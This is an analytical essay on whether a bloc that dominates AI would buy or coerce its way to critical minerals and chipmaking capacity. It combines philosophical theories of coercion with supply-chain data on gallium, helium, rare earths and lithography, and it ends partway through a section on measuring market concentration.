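# Critical minerals, computing power and coercion: would a dominant bloc buy what it needs or take it?

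## What does it mean to acquire resources without coercion?

States that lack a material at home can buy it abroad, pressure its owner to supply it, or take it. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends this old choice to new resources, because AI systems run on specialised chips, and the chips depend on materials, machines and factories that a few countries supply. A government that wants more AI may need gallium, a metal that refiners recover mostly while making aluminium; helium, which chipmakers use as a coolant; or an entire chip factory on another state's territory.

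If one group of states came to dominate these supplies, or the world economy because its AI was far ahead, it might keep paying for what it needed, or it might find that it no longer had to. Arguing about which is likelier requires some agreement on what counts as free exchange, which is hard to reach. A refusal to sell, for instance, can be an ordinary business decision or a way to force a government to give in.

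A critical mineral is one that a government lists as economically or militarily important and at risk of supply disruption. Refining turns ore or concentrate into a metal or compound pure enough for industry. Factories seldom buy ore, so a country with rich mines but no refinery still depends on whoever has one. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A bloc is a group of states, usually led by one power, that coordinate supply, investment and export controls (rules that ban the sale of a good abroad or require a licence for it). The United States and China are the obvious candidates to lead one, and the definitions below apply to both.

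### Threats and offers

Philosophers still argue about coercion mostly in terms that Robert Nozick set in a 1969 essay. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another if it wants to stop the other from doing something and announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it. The other party must also believe the announcement and hold back at least partly to avoid the consequence. For example, a bloc might tell Orvia, an invented country that refines gallium, to stop selling gallium to the bloc's rival or lose the use of the bloc's ports. If Orvia believes this and stops for that reason, the bloc has coerced it on Nozick's account.

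An ordinary sale has the same logical form as a threat. "Pay, or you get no gallium" also attaches an unwelcome consequence to a choice, and "your money or your life" could come from a robber or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, from a drug company selling a cure. The usual way to tell threats from offers is to take the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less and compare it with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. The robber's unwelcome half is "keep your wallet and I will hurt you". People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so this is a threat. A travel agent's unwelcome half is "don't pay and you get no holiday", which leaves the customer where she started, so this is an offer.

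*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) draws a similar line between threats, which lower a target's outside option (what it gets if it refuses the deal), and inducements, which raise the value of accepting.

### The baseline problem

Now suppose the bloc tells Orvia that it will get no AI chips unless it sells the bloc its gallium. If the bloc has never sold Orvia chips, this is an offer. But if it has sold them for twenty years, and Orvian hospitals and banks run on them, the same statement is a threat, because Orvia stands to lose something it was counting on. The bloc could reply that, if no treaty obliges it to sell, it is only choosing its customers, as any seller may.

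Nozick saw that "what would otherwise happen" can mean what one would predict or what ought to happen, and that the two sometimes differ. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave would expect, but a threat compared with how he ought to be treated. The same is true if a patron state that has taken a tenth of Orvia's gallium without payment for a century proposes to skip a year in return for a naval base. Orvia would be better off than it expected, but it would be giving up a base to keep gallium it should have been paid for anyway.

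When the two baselines differ, Nozick would use the one the recipient prefers. This gives the right answer for the slave, but it does not generalise. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences count when the baselines differ, they should always count. On that view, a power company coerces every customer who would rather have free electricity.

A test that identifies threats by comparing a proposal with what was predicted to happen can misclassify even ordinary price rises. An ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), sets out the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers a poorer offer and leaves them worse off than they were, without threatening anyone. A gallium refiner that doubles its price appears to be in the same position.

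Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the standard treatment, uses a moral baseline. In his account, a proposal is a threat if the proposer says that refusal will leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, which usually means violating its rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Threatening Orvia's cheese with a tariff that broke a trade treaty would meet the first condition but would not coerce Orvia, which could bear the cost. Cutting off the chips that run Orvia's hospitals might leave it no reasonable choice, but if nobody owes Orvia chips, the bloc's proposal would not be a threat in Wertheimer's sense, so it would not be coercion.

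That last verdict will seem wrong to many people, and it points to the test's weakness when the parties are states. Inside a country, courts and police settle who owes what to whom. Merchants and customers trade partly because the law stops them from taking what they want. Between states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* observes, no central authority makes and enforces such rules, so each side can choose an account of its rights under which it did nothing wrong.

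Judgments about whether economic pressure is coercive can differ widely, as they did over US measures against Nicaragua in the 1980s. The United States ended economic aid to Nicaragua's new government in 1981, cut the country's sugar import quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and imposed a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985. It also funded and armed rebels, the contras. Nicaragua argued that the economic measures added up to unlawful intervention in its affairs. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), in a single sentence with almost no reasoning. Elsewhere in the judgment, it gave the general rule that a state need not continue trading longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific legal obligation requires it to.

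In this case the two countries had a treaty, signed in 1956, that promised freedom of commerce and navigation and required a year's notice to end. Washington gave notice on the same day it declared the embargo. The judges found, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo broke the treaty. They thought the sugar cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that stopping aid could do so only in exceptional circumstances, since aid is voluntary. They also rejected the defence that the embargo was necessary to protect essential security interests, holding that under this treaty a state could not be the sole judge of what was necessary. Governments commonly defend controls on chips and minerals on security grounds, so the wording of such exceptions matters a good deal.

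So the embargo violated the treaty but not the customary rule against intervention. The judges decided only that customary law did not forbid this embargo, which does not establish that embargoes in general are not coercive.

The European Union defines economic coercion by its purpose. The European Commission's *Anti-Coercion Instrument* describes it as a foreign country's attempt to pressure the Union or a member state into a particular choice by applying, or threatening to apply, measures that affect trade or investment. This definition covers the twenty-year customer who suddenly loses its chips, whether or not the cutoff breaks a treaty. It also relies heavily on the judgment of whoever must decide what the purpose was. Under the EU's rules, a majority of member governments must first agree that coercion is taking place. Lukas Schaupp argues in the Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting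 a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper of November 2026, that political hesitation blocks the procedure at that first step.

### A working definition

For comparing what states do, the most usable definition of coercion is probably getting another party to act by force or by threatening to make it worse off than a stated baseline. Two baselines are worth stating every time: the parties' recent dealings, and what they already owe each other under treaties, contracts and the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force. A proposal that would leave Orvia below both is coercive on almost any view. If a proposal would leave Orvia below only the first, as a chip cut-off that no treaty forbids would, it is more honest to report that than to label the proposal simply coercive or not coercive.

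The words "or by force" are needed because Nozick dealt only with proposals, and soldiers can occupy a refinery without proposing anything. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes volitional coercion, which works through the victim's choice, from physical coercion, which works on the victim directly. An account of how states get minerals has to include both, or conquest would count as non-coercive.

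Nozick also held that a threat counts as coercion only if it succeeds. Others treat coercion as a technique that may fail, which seems the better choice for states. Under Nozick's definition, a bloc that threatened ten suppliers and got its way with three would have coerced only those three, because the other seven resisted.

The definition leaves open whether a given act of coercion is wrong. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is making a legitimate threat, but Kiener reports that one school of philosophers still counts it as coercion. On that view, sanctions that aim to make an invader withdraw would also be legitimate coercion.

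### A ladder of acquisition

There are many ways to acquire gallium between an auction and an invasion. They can be put in a rough order, which the example of Orvia can illustrate.

1. Open purchase. Orvia's refinery auctions a year's output, and a company from the bloc bids highest.
2. Purchase with a subsidy or an exclusive contract. The bloc's development bank lends Orvia the money for a second refinery at 1 per cent interest, and in return that refinery sells only to the bloc for fifteen years.
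3. Hard bargaining tied to aid or security. The bloc's air force protects Orvia, and its diplomats mention that talks on renewing the defence pact will go better once Orvia signs the gallium contract.
4. Threat to withhold trade. The bloc warns that it will stop licensing AI chips for Orvian data centres unless Orvia drops its other gallium customers.
5. Embargo or tariff meant to extract a concession. The bloc cancels the licences and puts a 60 per cent tariff on Orvian machinery until Orvia hands over a majority stake in the fab.
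6. Covert intervention. The bloc's intelligence service secretly funds an Orvian party that has promised to sell the refinery, and its hackers shut down the refinery's control system when the government stalls.
7. Blockade. Warships turn back every freighter that leaves Orvia with gallium for anyone else.
8. Seizure and conquest. Troops occupy the refinery and the fab, and the bloc annexes the province around them. Seizure can also happen without soldiers, as when a bloc government takes over an Orvian-owned fab on its own soil by decree.

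The methods are ordered by how directly each overrides the owner's choice, not by how much harm it does. A long embargo on a poor country can do more damage than a bloodless seizure. States also use several methods at once. The United States cut off aid to Nicaragua, imposed an embargo, secretly backed the contra rebels and mined the country's harbours. The International Court of Justice judged each of these separately, treating the support for the contras as coercive intervention and the mining as an unlawful use of force.

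A bloc can also subsidise production at home. The News International's *EU prepares for possible China trade war with €21bn minerals push* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU announced support for 46 projects worth €21bn to raise European supplies of lithium, gallium and rare earths by 2030. A bloc that spends this way has a better alternative to imports, and so less need to pressure other countries.

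The auction is an offer on any sensible baseline, and the blockade and the invasion fall below all of them. The cases in between are disputed, such as making the defence pact conditional on gallium. The bloc may let a pact lapse, and it may ask for gallium, so it is not obvious that linking the two wrongs Orvia. But blackmail has the same structure. Reporting a crime to the police is lawful, yet on some views that Kiener describes, threatening to report it unless the criminal does something unrelated is illegitimate because of the link between the two. Whether the bloc wrongs Orvia also depends heavily on when the pact expires. The bloc is naming its price for a new pact if the current one expires next spring, but it is threatening to break a promise if the pact has nine years to run.

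The bottom rungs may also involve coercion, because a sale can look free when the buyer has already closed off the alternatives. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute man on an island whose only prospective employer offers him a pittance. Taken alone, that is an offer, but Zimmerman would call it coercive if the employer had been stopping anyone from building boats, since the man could otherwise have left. In Orvia's case, the bloc might frighten off every other buyer with sanctions and then win the auction at a third of the old price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests locating the coercion in the interference rather than the offer. That seems right, and it means judging the sequence of events rather than the final contract.

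If the bloc interfered with nobody and was merely the only buyer, Zimmerman would call this exploitation rather than coercion. Joan McGregor disagrees, arguing that one party coerces another when it takes advantage of the other's dependence on it and of its own influence over whether the other suffers some serious evil. Her view is somewhat persuasive when a supplier faces starvation. Applied to minerals in general, however, it risks classifying a large share of hard bargains with a near-monopolist as coercion, and the difference between a stiff price and an embargo would start to blur.

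Whether a purchase is free of coercion also depends on who is selling. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that rich countries recognise autocrats as entitled to sell their countries' resources, and that the autocrats spend the proceeds on the weapons that keep them in power. If a general rules Orvia by force, the bloc can pay the full market price and threaten no one, yet still take gallium that Orvians never agreed to sell. Pogge adds that colonial conquest and later military intervention helped to decide which countries now dictate the terms of trade. Pushed far enough, this historical argument would taint nearly every mineral contract in the world, so it is of limited use for distinguishing one bloc's conduct from another's, but the narrower objection to buying from a ruler who holds power by force still applies.

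### Free of war and free of coercion

A dominant bloc can acquire resources without war and still use coercion, but people who ask whether it would behave peacefully often don't separate the two. Clayton and colleagues recount that during the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withdraw its support for Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack, and Britain agreed to pull its troops back from the canal. The threat was coercive even though the two allies never came close to fighting each other, and it helped to end a military occupation.

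Suppose instead a neighbour invades Orvia, captures the refinery and sells the gallium at the market price. A bloc that buys the gallium has coerced nobody, but its supply was obtained through war.

The law also treats the two questions differently. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Article 52 would void a gallium treaty that Orvia signed under threat from warships offshore, but not one that it signed to end an embargo.

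The stronger one side is, the less the absence of fighting shows that a trade was voluntary. Many threats are not believable because carrying them out after the other side has defied them would often hurt the coercer and achieve nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an exception for a coercer so powerful that it could carry out its threat with little effort. Weak states have little reason to defy such a power. The claim that a bloc far ahead in AI could dominate without aggression might therefore be true if aggression means only war, but false if it includes coercion. Orvia would sign the contract and ship the gallium because it feared the bloc's forces, but trade statistics would record a sale and lists of wars would omit the episode.

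## Which materials does an AI chip need, and where do they come from?

The Orvia examples used gallium because China produces nearly all of the world's supply. But the processors that train and run AI models are made from silicon, and gallium matters mainly in the parts around them, such as lasers and power converters. This section follows a chip from the quartz mine to the data centre to identify the suppliers a bloc would have to buy from or pressure.

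The most advanced chips require over 300 materials, according to *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Perhaps a dozen of them cause most of the concern about supply. The best public sources on those are the US Geological Survey (USGS) yearbook, *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, and the *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

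### From quartz to data centre

Manufacturers melt purified silicon in a crucible of fused quartz, slowly draw out a single crystal and slice it into wafers. Impurities in the crucible can get into the silicon, so the quartz has to be extremely pure. The best-known source is the area around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where two companies mine it along with feldspar and mica. Goodin (2026) reports in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* that Spruce Pine quartz is more than 99.999 per cent pure. In April 2025 China announced reserves of over 35 million tons, and initial tests reached a purity of 99.995 to 99.998 per cent. That is 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 in Spruce Pine quartz.

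Silicon is abundant. Furnaces turn quartzite into silicon metal, and chemical plants purify some of that into polysilicon, the feedstock for wafers. *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026) puts China's share of world output of silicon materials at almost 80 per cent in 2025, but the figure includes ferrosilicon for steelmaking, so it is a weak measure of how much chipmakers depend on China. The CSIS report *From Mine to Microchip* puts China's share of the polysilicon that semiconductors need at 75 per cent. That is probably too high, because most of the world's polysilicon goes into solar panels and Chinese plants mainly supply the solar industry. Japan and South Korea make most of the wafers.

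Lithography machines then print the circuits with light. The wafer first gets a coat of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japanese companies. Deep-ultraviolet machines use lasers filled largely with neon, while extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest features, make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Neon, krypton and xenon come from plants that separate air into its gases, so every country has the raw material, but few plants collect them. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) reports that the United States relies on imports for about half of its neon and 93 per cent of its krypton, and that chipmaking uses two-thirds of the krypton the country produces.

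Next come the layers. Hafnium oxide insulates the gates that switch transistors on and off, tungsten fills the vertical contacts, and copper and cobalt form the wiring. Tantalum lines the copper to stop it from spreading into the silicon. Each chip contains very little of any of these, but the mining is concentrated:

- China mined 67,000 of the world's 85,000 tons of tungsten in 2025, as Saloum (2026) reports in *Tungsten*.
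- The Democratic Republic of Congo mined 73 per cent of the world's cobalt, though Ewing (2026), in *Cobalt*, notes that China leads in refining it.
- Congo also mined about half of all tantalum, on the estimates in Friedline's *Tantalum* (2026). Landslides at one large Congolese mine helped push tantalum ore to its highest price in over two decades, as Reuters reported in *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026).

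Between layers, chipmakers etch and clean the wafer with hydrogen fluoride and other fluorine compounds, which are made from the mineral fluorspar. Helium carries heat away from the wafer during these steps. The machines also contain motors with rare-earth magnets, and China's position is much stronger in rare earths. It mines about 60 per cent of the world's supply, according to Mining Digital's summary of the IEA's findings, and refines over 90 per cent.

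Finally, a packaging plant joins the finished chip to a circuit board, using copper and sometimes palladium. In the data centre, gallium and indium compounds go into lasers and power parts. Germanium goes into the glass of the optical fibres, its largest American use (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*). Of these materials, data centres need only copper in bulk, for cables, transformers and cooling. The IEA projects in its outlook's *Executive summary* that copper supply will fall about 25 per cent short of demand in 2035.

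*Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) puts China's share of gallium at 99 per cent, the largest share for any material here. The shares below are for 2025 unless marked as older. The replacement times are rough judgements based on past shortages and announced projects, not published estimates.

| Material | Main job | Leading producer | By-product? | Time to replace the leader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
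| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for growing silicon | United States leads; no reliable share | Mined with feldspar and mica | Years; rival deposits less pure so far | Goodin |
| Silicon | Wafers | Refining: China, almost 80% (all grades) | No | Years for polysilicon, less for raw metal | Schnebele |
| Neon | Lithography lasers | Russia and Ukraine, 40–50% before 2022 | Yes, of air separation | About a year in 2022–23 | CSIS |
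| Fluorspar | Etching and cleaning | Mining: China, about 63% (older) | Mostly no | Months to a few years | CSIS |
| Tungsten | Contacts | Mining: China, 79% | Mostly no | Years; needs new mines | Saloum |
| Tantalum | Lining for copper wires | Mining: Congo, 52% | Partly | Years; needs new mines | Friedline |
| Cobalt | Wiring | Mining: Congo, 73%; refining: China leads | Yes, of copper and nickel | Years; needs new mines | Ewing |
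| Helium | Cooling wafers | United States, 43%; Qatar, 33% | Yes, of natural gas | Years for new plants | Goodin |
| Rare earths | Magnets in machines | Mining: China, about 60%; refining: over 90% | Partly | Into the 2030s for magnets | Mining Digital, IEA |
| Gallium | Lasers, radio and power parts | Refining: China, 99% | Yes, of aluminium and zinc | A few years | Schnebele |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, some chips | Refining: China, 60–68% (older) | Yes, of zinc and coal | A few years | CSIS |
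| Copper | Wiring, cables, transformers | Smelting capacity: China, 50% | No | Partly soon; smelters elsewhere have spare capacity | IEA |

China's lead in minerals comes more from its refineries than from its deposits. It ranked first in the production of 39 minerals in 2023, but its share of world reserves was far smaller, between 20 and 52 per cent, according to the USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). Australia has far more bauxite (aluminium ore) than China, but *From Mine to Microchip* reports that 97 per cent of its bauxite exports in 2022 went to China for refining. Other countries could do their own refining, but the IEA estimates that a refining project outside the leading country costs 20 to over 150 per cent more to build and about 50 per cent more to run.

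Rare earths are the hardest of these materials to source without China. Announced mines outside China could produce nearly 50,000 tons a year by 2035, but the IEA counts less than 40,000 tons of planned refining capacity, and only about 18,000 tons of capacity to make metals, alloys and magnets. Ore from a new Australian or American mine may therefore still have to go to China for processing.

### What a gallium cut-off would hit

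Leading-edge logic chips, the ones that do the calculating, have transistors built in silicon. Chipmakers add traces of other elements, sometimes including gallium, to adjust how the silicon conducts, and minute amounts of germanium to help electrons move faster. These quantities are tiny compared with what goes into a chip whose wafer is itself a gallium compound. CSIS describes gallium, germanium and graphite as "essential to high-performance chips", and plenty of news coverage puts it similarly. A reader could easily conclude that AI processors couldn't be made without Chinese gallium, which is wrong, or at least badly misleading.

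Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride chips are a different product from AI chips. Both materials can work at higher frequencies than silicon, and gallium nitride also withstands higher voltages and temperatures. That makes them useful in radar, satellite links, mobile networks, lasers and power converters. Schnebele finds no effective substitute in many defence uses. Other uses have partial substitutes. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some infrared lasers, and CSIS points to silicon carbide as an alternative to gallium nitride.

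A gallium cut-off would reach radar and telecoms manufacturers first. AI companies would face late deliveries of optical links or power supplies, which could be serious because processors that cannot exchange data are not much use for training a model. But the fab that makes the processors could keep running, and the data centre's builder would have more ways around the problem than a radar maker.

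### Why a high price may not bring more supply

A by-product metal is one that a plant recovers while producing something else, so its supply responds weakly to its own price. For example, a zinc mine in Tennessee that also supplied germanium suspended operations in November 2023. The average European price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 a kilogram that year to $1,991 in 2024 and $4,100 in 2025. Tolcin still listed the mine as suspended in February 2026, presumably because its owners were basing their decision on the zinc market.

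A ton of bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium on average. At the average US import price of $580 a kilogram, the world's entire primary gallium output in 2025, about 900 tons, would have been worth roughly $520m, too little to justify expanding the aluminium industry. But gallium production could grow without more bauxite. Figures in *From Mine to Microchip* imply that the world mined about 400 million tons of bauxite in 2022, which would have held some 20,000 tons of gallium. Refiners recover less than a twentieth of that. The rest goes to waste because most alumina refineries (plants that turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium) have no equipment to extract it.

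A high gallium price can therefore increase production once somebody installs the equipment, but investors must believe the price will last. China had the capacity to make 1,600 tons in 2025 and made about 900, so it could flood the market soon after a competitor opened. The quantities needed are small, however. American companies reported using 19 tons of gallium metal in 2025, and Schnebele estimates that countries such as Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan still have about 100 tons of idle annual capacity between them. It is unclear how much of that capacity would restart, since some of the plants stopped more than a decade ago.

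By-product supply also depends on smelters that may close. Mining companies normally pay a smelter a fee to turn their concentrate into metal. The benchmark fee for copper fell to zero in 2026, and fees for zinc and lead went negative, so smelters in effect pay to do the work. The IEA attributes this to scarce concentrate and rapid expansion in China, whose share of world copper smelting capacity has risen from about 15 per cent in 2005 to 50 per cent. When a smelter in Europe or America closes, its by-product output is lost too. But smelters now rely on by-product sales for more of their income, so the prices of minor metals may start to influence whether a plant stays open.

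### How a cheap input can stop a factory

Rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of the value of a car, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would raise the cost of the car by 0.1 per cent. Yet when China restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025, some carmakers slowed or temporarily halted production, because motors built with rare-earth magnets do not work without them.

Suppose a chip fab sells each finished wafer for $10,000 and uses $10 worth of a gas to make it. If the price of the gas rises tenfold, the wafer costs $90 more to produce, less than 1 per cent of its price. If the gas runs out, the fab can't make the wafer and loses the whole $10,000 sale. A material's cost share therefore measures how much a price rise would hurt, but is almost useless for judging the harm from a stoppage.

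A fab cannot simply switch to whichever supplier has stock, because impurities ruin chips and a new supplier has to show that its material is good enough. The IEA notes that tuning a process to pass certification is often slow. One American polysilicon plant announced at the end of 2024 that it would stop production after failing to meet its customer's requirements for quality and volume. Only one or two companies make the specialised equipment for refining ultra-pure gallium.

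The same arithmetic also protects the chipmaker, because a buyer that can easily pay ten times the old price will outbid nearly everyone else who wants the gas. In a general shortage, the chipmaker should be among the last to go without, provided that the gas is on sale somewhere and other users can give it up. A targeted embargo is more dangerous in principle, because the seller refuses to sell to the chipmaker even at a high price.

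In practice, goods get through targeted embargoes. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. American imports of gallium metal still more than doubled in 2025, at an average price about 30 per cent higher. According to *From Mine to Microchip*, USGS had estimated that losing 30 per cent of gallium supply could cut American output by $602bn. The ban did not test that estimate, because it did not reduce American supply, but it suggests that a physical loss on that scale is harder to inflict than China's 99 per cent share would imply.

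Chipmakers came through two earlier disruptions fairly well. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut the world's neon supply by as much as 40 to 50 per cent, and prices surged. CSIS found that the major chipmakers drew on reserves and adjusted their lithography to use less neon, and a year later the price was almost back to its pre-war level. In 2019 Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea in a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean chipmakers turned to domestic plants and other importers, and their output did not suffer significantly. However, experts worried about the quality of the domestic product, and South Korea became more dependent on China.

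### The helium shock of 2026

Chipmakers need helium, which comes mostly from natural gas plants, so helium production stops when gas production does. Neon is a possible substitute, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) estimates that it might cost 10,000 times as much. In 2025 the world produced about 190 million cubic metres of helium, of which the United States supplied 81 million and Qatar 63 million. Taiwan, home of the leading maker of AI processors, relied on Qatar for much of its helium.

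Early in 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, during its war with the United States and Israel. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatari infrastructure. Together, the closure and the strikes cut off about 30 per cent of the world's helium supply, which was still missing in November. Export restrictions by other governments then made the shortage somewhat worse. Russia, the third-largest producer, imposed temporary export controls in April to protect its domestic supply, as St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. China banned helium exports in July, but it had produced only about 3 million cubic metres in 2025, so the ban cannot have reduced world supply much.

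Buyers turned to American helium, which could fill only part of the gap. The United States exported 38 million cubic metres in 2025. To replace Qatar's output as well, it would have had to export 101 million, more than American producers sold at home and abroad combined that year. The country also had no federal reserve to draw on, because the government had completed the sale of its helium system to Messer, an industrial gas company, in 2024. New plants take time to build, so the world had to use less helium for most of 2026.

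Chip factories seem to have kept running through the helium shortage. In March, the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix said that it had varied suppliers and enough stock, and that there was "almost no chance" of an effect. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading-edge processors, did not expect a notable impact, according to *Qatar helium shutdown disrupts global semiconductor supply chains*. But both companies spoke early in the shortage, and they have an incentive to reassure their customers. Better evidence comes from November, when Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant shutting down. That is one expert's impression, but closures at a large factory would be hard to hide.

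The IEA reports that the helium shortage affected semiconductor manufacturing and medical technology, but does not quantify either effect. Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted allocations. The effect seems to have been rationing and higher costs rather than lost output. Chip prices do not help settle this, because AI companies were greatly increasing their demand for chips over the same months, which alone would have pushed prices up.

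The most likely explanation is that other users cut back. In the United States, balloons and other lifting uses take 17 per cent of helium, welding 8 per cent and diving 5 per cent. Goodin lists at least partial substitutes for all three. Together they take 30 per cent, about the same as the share of world supply that was lost. The match is a coincidence, and other countries use helium differently, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much demand could be cut. Chipmakers account for only part of a category that takes 17 per cent, and they can pay more than balloon sellers. At the 2025 base price of about $12 a cubic metre, Qatar's entire annual output would have cost roughly $750m.

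The shock is good evidence about shortages in an open market but weaker evidence about an embargo, because Iran was not trying to deprive Taiwan in particular and any chipmaker with money could still bid for American gas. A shortage of a material with a single dominant refiner and fewer low-value users might play out differently. The closure also disrupted sulphur supplies, because half of the seaborne trade in sulphur passes through the strait. Refiners need sulphuric acid to process copper, cobalt and rare earths. When China curbed its own acid exports in May, acid overtook energy as the largest cost for some producers, according to the IEA.

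In October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers. An official called helium a potential "single point of failure". Most other countries are now exposed to the United States as a supplier. On 2025 figures, removing Qatar's output raises the American share of world supply from 43 per cent to about 64 per cent, even if American production doesn't increase.

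## Who makes the tools and chips, and does any bloc control the whole chain?

China refines most of the minerals that chipmakers worry about, but the companies that turn refined materials into AI processors are mostly American, Taiwanese, South Korean, Japanese and Dutch. At several stages of production, a single company has most of the market. The market shares below are analysts' estimates for 2024 or 2025, rounded, and may have changed by several percentage points since, especially in memory.

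| Stage | Leader | Approximate share | Closest Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, United States | 31%; Cadence, also American, has 30% | Empyrean: usable for simpler chips |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, United States | 80% or more of sales by specialist chip companies | Huawei: weaker chips, linked in larger numbers |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | A prototype |
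| Other process tools | Applied Materials, United States | About 20% | Naura and AMEC: good at etching, weak in inspection |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90% | SMIC: several years behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, South Korea | About 60% | CXMT: one or two generations behind |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Most AI processors; no reliable figure | JCET: strong in ordinary packaging |

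### From a design to a working processor

A modern AI processor can have 200 billion transistors, far too many for anyone to place by hand. Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and design software turns that description into a layout and checks it for errors. The software has to match a particular fab's manufacturing process, so Synopsys and Cadence work with TSMC years before a new process becomes available. Empyrean sells tools for many of the same steps but has had much less access to the most advanced processes.

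Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to make them. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, largely for their own data centres, so Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power, perhaps 60 per cent, is lower than its share of sales. Huawei's Ascend 910C is well behind Nvidia's current chips, and Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system, which went on sale in 2025, connects 384 Ascend chips and has more raw computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period, but it uses roughly four times as much electricity. China is building power stations fast enough to tolerate the extra demand.

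Evidence from late 2026 on how well China manages without Nvidia is mixed. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites a June Associated Press report that US export controls had helped China's chipmakers grow faster and weakened Nvidia's position there. However, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) links to a November report that developers had trained leading Chinese models on Nvidia chips that China was not supposed to have. Both reports can be true, because Chinese companies may buy more domestic chips every year and still prefer Nvidia's for the hardest work.

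Lithography is China's largest gap. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the deep-ultraviolet light in older machines. An EUV machine can therefore print in one pass a pattern that older machines need several passes to print. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. An EUV machine sells for roughly $200m, and ASML is the only company that makes one. ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German, and on a light source that its subsidiary makes in California.

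Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in Shenzhen. It generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The other process tools deposit thin layers on the wafer, etch them away and inspect for defects. Applied Materials has about a fifth of the overall market, but single companies dominate some specialised segments. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes around nine-tenths of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, and the American company KLA sells more than half of the inspection equipment. Chinese toolmakers have gained ground quickly in etching and cleaning. They have been helped by an official demand, reported by Reuters at the end of 2025, that chipmakers buy at least half the equipment for new capacity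 from domestic suppliers.

TSMC's only rivals in making the most advanced chips are Samsung and Intel. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, cannot buy EUV machines, but it has used repeated passes with deep-ultraviolet machines to make chips of the class that TSMC introduced in 2018. In late 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a chip in a Huawei phone was made with a denser SMIC process, though this still fell short of what TSMC had offered since 2020.

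Making a chip is easier than making it cheaply. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 processors. A fab with an 80 per cent yield gets 48 working processors from it, and a fab with a 30 per cent yield gets 18, so the second fab needs almost three times as many wafers and as much machine time for the same output. SMIC does not publish its yields on AI chips. Outside estimates vary too much to rely on, but nearly all are well below TSMC's yields.

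A processor also needs a fast enough supply of data to avoid sitting idle. High-bandwidth memory provides this by stacking memory chips and running thousands of vertical connections through the stack. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron made practically all of it in 2025. CXMT, the Chinese contender, was then trying to mass-produce an older generation. The supply of memory may limit how many AI chips a Chinese company can build as much as the supply of processors does.

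Advanced packaging connects processors to memory. TSMC's method places the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon, with much finer wiring than a circuit board allows. A shortage of packaging capacity limited Nvidia's sales in 2023 and 2024, even though TSMC could make enough processors. China lags less in packaging than in lithography, because its packaging companies are already among the world's largest and the machines are less specialized.

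### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index puts these stages and the minerals on one scale. It is the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

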